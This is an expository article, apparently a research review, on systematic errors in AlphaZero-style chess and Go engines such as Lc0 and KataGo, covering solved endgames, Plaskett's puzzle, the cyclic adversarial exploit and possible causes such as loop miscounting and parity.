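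In the five-piece position, White has a king on d5, a rook on e7 and a queen on g1 against a king on a8 and a queen on f5. Both the policy and the value favour Re5, which wins. The search also selects Re5 for the first 36 simulations, then selects one drawing move or another until it reaches 80,187 simulations. In the sample of this ending, Haque found 27 positions where the policy was right and all three searches were wrong.

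### Mistakes that only delay a win

All these counts leave out moves that make a win slower. If White has mate in 10 and plays a move after which the quickest mate takes 30, the position is still won, so the move counts as correct. This is reasonable for one move, but an engine could play only moves that count as correct and still draw, because the 50-move count can run out before it gives mate. Queen against rook has no pawns, so only a capture can restart the count.

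Haque and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how often this happens. Their experiment can't show it because Lc0 makes only one move in each position instead of playing out the ending. Lc0's developers have added an output that predicts how many moves remain in the game, and *Chess AI* credits it with helping the engine in endgames. A fair test would have Lc0 play won positions against a tablebase and count the draws.

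### Lc0 and Stockfish on the same endings

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines on 17 endings with three to five pieces. It used a 1% sample of the five-piece positions, all of which had two white pieces against a black pawn, besides the kings. Neither engine searched in the main test. Stockfish's network only scores positions, so its "policy" presumably means the move that leads to the best score.

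Lc0 made mistakes in 1.32% of the won positions and 1.07% of the drawn ones, while Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones. Lc0 did better in most four-piece endings. With a rook against a pawn, for example, it failed in 1.2% of the won positions and Stockfish in 3.6%. Stockfish did better in three-piece endings and most five-piece endings. Its worst ending was bishop and knight against pawn, where it misplayed 7.5% of the drawn positions, about twice Lc0's rate.

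Sadmine and colleagues also measured average centipawn loss, a common measure of a player's accuracy over many moves. The loss for each move is how far its evaluation falls short of the best move's, in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). If the best move leaves a player 1.5 pawns ahead and the move played leaves them 0.3 ahead, the loss is 120 centipawns.

They calculated this measure for four-piece positions in which exactly one engine was wrong. The average was -408 centipawns when Lc0 made the mistake and 282 when Stockfish did. They conclude that Lc0 evaluates its own mistakes more accurately, but the evidence is weak. They don't explain why the averages have opposite signs, and the standard deviations are more than four times as large as the averages, so neither average describes a typical mistake. The measure also adds little when a tablebase already gives the exact result of each move.

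The comparison is even weaker evidence about the engines at full strength. Sadmine and colleagues set both to a rating of 2850, the maximum Stockfish's rating option allowed. Their Lc0 also failed in 0.34% of rook-against-rook positions, compared with 0.01% for the policy of Haque's strong network, so they evidently used a weaker network. When they gave each engine 400 nodes of search in a few endings where the two had differed, both made far fewer mistakes and Lc0 stayed ahead, but 400 nodes is a normal search for Lc0 and a tiny one for Stockfish.

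They did find one pattern that a beginner would notice. With queen and rook against a pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the won positions Stockfish got wrong, but in only 57.5% of the positions it got right. Lc0 showed the opposite pattern in all eight endings of this kind, with White attacking the pawn less often in the positions Lc0 got wrong than in those it got right.

### KataGo against an exact solver

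Some Go endgame puzzles also have exact solutions. In these puzzles, stones that nobody can capture divide the board into small independent areas. Müller's solver calculates what each area is worth and combines the results to find the best move, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long.

Husna and Müller used this solver to test KataGo. They started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point. They added a version of each with the areas more clearly separated, 126 positions from perfectly played continuations, and 371 from simplified versions of one problem. The table gives the percentage of positions in which KataGo chose a move that preserved the best result, averaged over five runs.

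| Positions | Weak, policy | Weak, 100 simulations | Strong, policy | Strong, 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0 | 43.6 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| 22 clearer versions | 35.5 | 40.9 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| 126 from perfect play | 78.4 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| 371 simplified | 95.8 | 97.4 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have several winning moves. Many of the positions also come from the same few problems, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated positions would.

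More search helped KataGo less reliably than it helped Lc0. Husna and Müller doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 simulations. The weak network improved steadily but solved only about 60% of the two harder sets. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In one problem, it found a winning move after 1,600 simulations but later switched to a losing one. In another, only K1 wins, but after 25,600 simulations nearly all the search went to F11, which loses. The engine's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, although White had a forced win.

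This is because a move in these problems can lose the game by being worth a fraction of a point less than another, and KataGo gives both nearly the same value. Husna and Müller write that KataGo also goes wrong in some simple endgames, particularly those with long corridors of similar worth, where it often prefers a small capture. Someone could look for that pattern, but most amateurs couldn't calculate the right order of moves either, so it's a weaker example of a blind spot than a misread ladder.

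Husna and Müller also had KataGo play positions out against the solver. With 500 simulations a move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games from the 126 positions. This is lower than its success rate on single moves because one mistake is enough to lose. An engine that is right 99% of the time and has to find ten critical moves keeps the win in about 90% of games.

KataGo was also scored on how often it found the move that gains most locally, which isn't always necessary to win. In positions from perfect play where one move is clearly best in this sense, the strong policy found that move 82% of the time and found some winning move 93% of the time. The 11-point difference consists of moves that gain less locally but still win.

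### Plaskett's puzzle

Gijs van Breukelen composed a chess puzzle in 1970 that became famous in 1987, when grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White has a pawn one step from promotion, but if White promotes it to a queen at once, a black knight gives check and then captures the queen. In the corrected version, White starts with 1.Nf6+, gives up the knight two moves later, promotes the pawn, lets Black take the new queen, and eventually mates with little more than a bishop. The mate is 29 single moves deep, counting both White's and Black's moves.

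*Chess AI* reports that Stockfish 14 found the mate but Lc0 did not, even after 60 million simulations. The paper's 2021 preprint estimates that Lc0 had about 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, based on the hardware that an engine tournament treats as fair.

Lc0's network gave 1.Nf6+ a prior of 7.4%, about half the 15.75% it gave another knight move, 1.Nxe3. But 1.Nxe3 received 92.4% of the simulations and 1.Nf6+ only 0.36%, or about 216,000. Lc0 evaluated every first move as losing, and in such positions its search favours the move predicted to prolong the game, here 1.Nxe3. The value of 1.Nf6+ couldn't correct this, because White is far behind in material until almost the end of the line.

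When someone played 1.Nf6+ on the board, Lc0 found the mate after 5.5 million simulations, compared with about 500 million positions for Stockfish. So it could solve the rest of the puzzle, but not while spending 0.36% of its search there. If a move's average stays below the favourite's by a fixed gap, the selection formula gives it roughly

c × prior × √N ÷ gap

simulations, where N is the total. To get from 216,000 to 5.5 million, a factor of 25, N would have to grow by a factor of about 650, to some 39 billion. Even if the move kept its 0.36% share, the search would need 1.5 billion. These are rough figures, since the gap and c both change during a search. But they show how expensive a low prior can be.

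Strong grandmasters also failed to solve this puzzle, so by the definition used here it is a hard position, not a blind spot. It is also a single position, chosen for its difficulty.

### A blunder in a championship match

Lc0 has also neglected moves in real games. In January 2021, it lost game 49 of the Season 20 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) to Stockfish from an only slightly worse position. In *Anatomy of a blunder*, Sadler (2021) reconstructed the loss by running a similar version of Lc0 on a home computer.

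Lc0 played 78...Kh8, moving its king into the corner. Stockfish preferred 78...Rf4, and its advantage rose from about half a pawn to nearly a whole one. In Sadler's reconstruction, Lc0 ran 64.2 million simulations and spent 98.9% of them on 78...Kh8 and about 0.1% on 78...Rf4. Sadler compares this to tunnel vision. However, 0.1% is still about 64,000 simulations, so Lc0 did search the rook move. It must have valued the positions that followed too low, or those after the king move too high.

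The decisive mistake came two moves later. Lc0 played 80...Bd7 after ten seconds and 1.8 million simulations, which allowed Stockfish to sacrifice a knight with 81.Nf5. Sadler's version had set 81.Nf5 aside after about 16,000 simulations because it had found a defence, but it had missed that White could then offer the queen with 84.Qg5. It detected the danger only after 8.4 million simulations, which would have taken the tournament machine about a minute.

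Unlike the endgame studies, this example has no exact solution. The preference for 78...Rf4 is based on the evaluation of another engine, Stockfish, and the shares of the search come from Sadler's computer. The refutation of 80...Bd7 is much more certain, because a person can follow the main line until Black has to give up material or be mated.

### Newer networks

The Lc0 networks Haque tested date from 2021 or earlier, before Lc0 adopted transformers, and nobody seems to have published a tablebase test of newer ones. One obstacle is the time such tests take. Haque needed 30 days to test the queen-against-queen endgame with the policy and three sizes of search.

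*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a newer Lc0 network solved 88.6% of puzzles using its policy alone, 95.9% when choosing moves by its value estimates, and 99.6% with a modest search of 400 simulations. So the policy still misses many correct moves that the same network finds using its values or search.

Sandmann and colleagues looked for the cause by reading out the move that this network would choose after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final policy chose another. In 87% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. The network's value estimate was higher after the correct move in 97% of cases. When they altered the network's internal activity to weaken its preference for safe play, it chose the right move in 71.7% of these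 puzzles.

This preference is sensible in most positions, where giving up a piece just loses it, but it also lowers the prior of the kind of move that solves Plaskett's puzzle. A small search can usually make up for the low prior in an ordinary puzzle because the reward comes within a few moves, but no one appears to have repeated the Plaskett test with a transformer.

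## What do these failures share with the cyclic exploit?

The cyclic exploit has more in common with misread ladders and miscounted liberties than with Plaskett's puzzle. In all three Go failures, the network has to combine facts from many connected points and gets only an approximate answer. The low prior probability that led the engine to overlook the winning sacrifice in Plaskett's puzzle explains only a little of the cyclic exploit. Almost all of these failures, including the exploit, also involve a lack of training examples, but that alone doesn't predict which positions an engine will get wrong.

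### How well the exploit works

Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, but its win rate fell from 97.3% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations a move to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline shows that more search helps KataGo, though very slowly.

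The team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of these positions with 5,000 simulations, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. The adversary in these games was an earlier one, trained against at most 256 simulations. The final adversary had trained against up to 131,072, and its traps took more moves to play out. In its wins against ten million simulations, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 for the earlier adversary. Wang and colleagues then took five games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations and gave it a billion simulations at its last chance to win, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

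Eight moves is too short a sequence for length alone to explain the failure of a search with a billion simulations. By the formula used earlier for ladders, a search that size can reach eight moves ahead if each move has a prior of about 7.5%, whereas a 48-move ladder needs about 65%. Either some of the capturing moves have very low priors, or the network still rates the group as safe a few moves before the capture, so the search rarely explores further.

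### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, without retraining it, against two other engines. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 simulations and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either engine, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of the engine it was playing. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows two wins over Leela Zero by 354.5 and 367.5 points. With 6.5 points of compensation for White, those margins mean the adversary held all 361 points on the board.

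People transfer the exploit to other engines much better than the adversary does because they can adapt to each opponent. The Go expert beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 simulations. He also beat a public KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost always beat anyone. Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The weakness is therefore common to many engines, and the adversary's low win rates mostly reflect how closely its moves were tuned to KataGo.

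### Counting around a loop

Wu suspects that the network evaluates a group by passing information along its stones and doesn't detect when that information returns to a point it has already visited. The network would then count the same liberties again and rate the group as very safe. For example, if it passed a running count around a ring of stones with three liberties, the count would reach six after a second lap and nine after a third, whereas in a chain with two ends it would stop at three.

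Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop matters by editing positions. In one position, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the loop but leaves the group just as dead, the best move the same and the score within a point. Many KataGo networks still evaluate the two boards very differently. Two or three channels in layer 26 of the network differ between the two positions across the whole board, and later training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. The channels showed no such difference when the loop was already broken before the edit.

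These comparisons are good evidence that the network responds to the loop, but they don't show that it counts liberties twice. Wang and colleagues also caution that the error may start before layer 26.

After about 220 million training steps, before it relied on loops, the adversary was already beating a version of KataGo that played without search by luring it into building large groups that were about to run out of liberties. Most of these groups weren't loops, so the adversary had found a broader weakness in judging large groups, and loops seem to be an extreme case of it. Search could correct this broader weakness, since KataGo with 4,096 simulations still won nearly every game.

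Wu has also suggested that a convolutional network learns a local way of judging groups that fails on larger ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this with their transformer engine. At 512 simulations, it lost 2.5% of games to the original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it, and it misjudged loops even on 11-by-11 boards. They conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect self-play instead. The result shows that the weakness can arise without convolution. But a transformer may also learn to pass information between neighbouring stones, so Wu's account of the double count could still be right.

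### Too few examples

Large loops are rare in normal play, as are the scattered stones of the passing attack, the gift of two stones, most variations of the flying dagger, real fortresses, and pointless stones deep inside settled territory. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an engine that plays only against itself can learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on loops.

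The best evidence for this cause comes from adding the missing positions to training. Doing so stopped the known gift attack and taught Zahavy and colleagues' small AlphaZero nearly all of their fortresses. It also stopped each known version of the cyclic attack, but new versions kept appearing.

Still, strong engines handle many positions they have never seen. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) measured this ability in a transformer with 270 million weights, which they trained to imitate Stockfish's moves on about 528 million positions. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as boards with three white queens or with one player's two bishops on squares of the same colour. They tested the network on those boards and on stranger ones.

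| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Random boards with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network did nearly as well on the unfamiliar puzzles as on the ordinary ones. The larger drops are harder to interpret because agreement with Stockfish is a poor measure when many moves are good. A player with three queens can often win in several ways, and in the last row White has at least two rooks and three knights against a bare king. Even so, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten in only 13.8% of those positions, so some of the decline is probably real.

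The results of full games were also mixed. In tournaments with five weakened versions of Stockfish, Mészáros and colleagues' network came third in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960, and last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Even in Horde, about 96% of its moves were legal, and it won 76 of 250 games as Black, which required capturing every pawn instead of giving mate. The network used neither search nor self-play, so these results don't measure how well an AlphaZero-style engine would play. But they do show that a network can play an unfamiliar position without blundering.

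A shortage of training examples therefore explains why an error survives training better than it explains why the error arises. It doesn't explain Lc0's worst contradictions in ordinary middlegames well, such as its recommendation of a rook move that allowed mate. It also only partly explains the ladder problem, because training games often include the start of a ladder but rarely play it out.

### Approximating an exact calculation

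Nim is a better test of whether self-play can teach an exact calculation, because a short rule gives the right move in every position. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The rule is to write each heap's size in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against best play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even.

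In Nim, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. From left to right, the columns contain 1, 2, 2 and 5 ones. Removing the whole heap of nine wins because it changes the counts to 0, 2, 2 and 4, which are all even. Only whether each count is odd or even matters, so an approximate count is useless. Zhou and Riis (2022) point out in *Impartial Games* that hiding even a small part of a Nim board can make the rest worthless for judging who is ahead, whereas most of a chess or Go board still gives a fair idea.

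Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style player on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, where the heaps start with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time, and the search ran 50, 60 and 100 simulations a move. They checked how often the network's value had the right sign. The table's last column gives the score, calculated from the rule above, of a program that always answers "win".

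| Heaps | Possible positions | Network's value correct | Always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

A score of 90% on the five-heap game doesn't show that the network learned parity. The player to move loses in only 384 of the 3,840 positions, so always predicting a win would score 90% too. Zhou and Riis compare the network's scores with the 50% expected from random guessing, and conclude that it learned the five-heap game fairly well. Better evidence comes from the policy, which chose winning moves much more often than chance with five heaps but hardly more often than chance with seven. At the start of the seven-heap game, only about 2% of more than four million search simulations went to the three winning moves combined.

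One five-heap position shows how the policy and value can fail together. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the network gave 97.4% of its prior to taking eight. The winning move received one of the first 65,536 simulations and about nine of the first four million. Zhou and Riis attribute this to the prior. However, the main alternatives already had losing values in the search, so a single high value for the winning move would have made the search return to it immediately. The network must therefore have misjudged the position after that move too.

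Zhou and Riis tested whether the network or the training method was at fault by replacing the network with lookup tables that store a separate policy and value for every position. With five heaps and the same training settings, the table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, while its values were about equally accurate. This suggests that the network has particular trouble learning which move to play. The cause of the larger failure is less clear, because learning broke down at seven heaps and this test used five.

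In a second control, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to remove one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This shows that the program and its board format work, but the new game is easier in every way, so the control can't show that parity in particular was the obstacle.

Zhou and Riis also cite their earlier work on parity outside games, in which a modest share of wrong labels left a network doing no better than guessing on strings of moderate length. Self-play produces wrong labels whenever a weak player loses from a winning position. Zhou and Riis tried only one kind of network on Nim, with small searches, and acknowledge that other designs might do better.

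Research on Lc0 suggests that networks may do more than match patterns. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) found that Lc0's network represents future moves even when it runs without search. A simple probe of the network's internal activity could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where Lc0 found a single best line. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

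The two sets of results fit together if networks learn a calculation most easily when part of it already helps. Seeing one move ahead improves an engine's play, and seeing two improves it more. But half a parity calculation doesn't help, and neither does a ladder signal that stops before it reaches the breaker. A method that counts liberties correctly for every group without a loop is almost always good enough, so training rarely penalises its errors on groups with loops. This is an interpretation, and nobody seems to have tested it by tracing all of these calculations in one network.

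Inexact calculation best explains the failures with ladders and large liberty counts, because giving the network the answer removed most of the problem. It probably also contributes to the failures with fortresses, where one gap decides whether a wall holds, and with KataGo's endgame puzzles, where fractions of a point decide the game. It explains the gift attack poorly, since the danger is only two or three moves away in one small area. It also explains early passing poorly, because the adversary's own network learned to predict the score accurately.

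### A good move with a low prior

When an engine neglects a move because of a low prior, playing that move on the board should help. This worked in Plaskett's puzzle and in the ladder position where Leela Zero had almost never searched Black's escape. Low priors also explain part of the flying dagger failure and many of the blunders after added stones.

In the cyclic exploit, by contrast, the adversary plays out its attack on the board, and KataGo often stays confident almost until the capture. Low priors may still keep the search from exploring some of the capturing moves, but KataGo loses mainly because its value estimate is wrong.

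Zhou and Riis describe a chess position in which a low prior is an even less likely explanation. Lc0 had a forced mate in five that began with a rook move. Its network gave that move a prior of 16.5%, the second highest, but the search still hadn't found the mate after more than a million simulations. The network gave the rook move a value of 0.27 and its top choice 0.29. Neither the prior nor the value strongly disfavoured the right move at the first step, so the problem must have come later in the line.

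Low priors also don't explain misjudged fortresses, early passing, or the endgames in which the policy ranked the right move first but the search then chose another.

### Misleading cues

A network can learn a cue that is usually reliable and keep relying on it in positions where the cue is wrong. Researchers can test for this by changing the cue without changing the right answer. Lan and colleagues reordered the latest moves, and Zahavy and colleagues added a useless bishop to a fortress. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test by editing the loops, and by that test the closed loop is a misleading cue that makes a dead group look alive.

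Removing a cue can create a new weakness. Mészáros and colleagues' network receives no earlier moves, so it can't depend on the last move. But it also can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, and opponents on the public server Lichess drew many games against it by repetition.

The explanation works less well where nobody has identified the cue. Lc0's contradictory evaluations still have no known pattern, and the errors in solved endgames have only weak ones. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim and found that Lc0's policy gave 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. This looks like a parity failure, although the network's value estimate was correctly higher for the winning move and the search switched to that move after three positions. A single example can't show which feature caused the policy's error.

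### Comparing the failures

The table uses results for AlphaZero-style engines where they exist. In the column on forcing, "yes" means an opponent has steered real games into the error.

| Failure | Can an amateur see the error? | Can an opponent force it? | Does it appear across engines? | Does more search help? | What remedy worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slowly; 72% losses at ten million simulations | Training, against known versions only |
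| Added stones | Usually | No | Yes, in four Go engines | Yes, at 50 simulations; above 100 not tested | Averaging over two move orders, partly |
| Contradictory chess values | Sometimes | Not tested | Yes, in Lc0 and Stockfish | Yes | More search |
| Misread ladders | Usually | Yes, against early Leela Zero | Yes | Slowly | Ladder inputs |
| Passing too early | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes | A restriction on passing |
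| Gift of two stones | Yes | Yes | Not tested outside KataGo | Yes | Training on such positions |
| Flying dagger | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Training on such positions |
| Miscounted liberties | Yes | Yes, without search | Reported, not measured | Yes, in the early adversary's games | Liberty inputs, for plain counts |
| Misjudged fortresses | Often | Not tested | Yes | Slightly | Training on similar positions |
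| Errors in solved endgames | Not tested | Not tested | Yes | Yes for Lc0, unreliably for KataGo | More training and search |
| Neglected sacrifices | Not in Plaskett's puzzle; otherwise not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, but very slowly in Plaskett's puzzle | More search |

### Whole games and single positions

The biggest difference is that the cyclic exploit repeatedly wins whole games from the normal starting position. Most of the other failures are isolated positions that researchers found in a database, composed, or built by altering a game. Wang and colleagues made an extreme example by hand, a board on which Black wins by connecting a row of groups. Whenever White plays between two groups, Black only has to join them. A person can follow this rule easily, but KataGo, playing both sides, loses as Black 40% of the time. If Black had to answer correctly 20 times, an error rate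 of 2.5% per answer would be enough to produce that loss rate. No opponent could get KataGo into such a position, so the weakness doesn't affect its results in games.

The gift attack, early passing and the flying dagger are closer to the cyclic exploit because an opponent can trigger them. Wang and colleagues argue that the cyclic exploit is still unusual because it works even against very large searches, reliably wins the game, and doesn't need an exact sequence of moves or arrangement of stones.

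KataGo's normal play also helps the adversary. The adversary starts with a small group that would usually be dead and lets KataGo surround it, which is normally good play but also completes the loop. Meanwhile, the adversary gives up most of the rest of the board, so KataGo is far ahead and has little reason to use a move for safety. In chess, an opponent who wants a fortress also needs the engine to help block the pawns.
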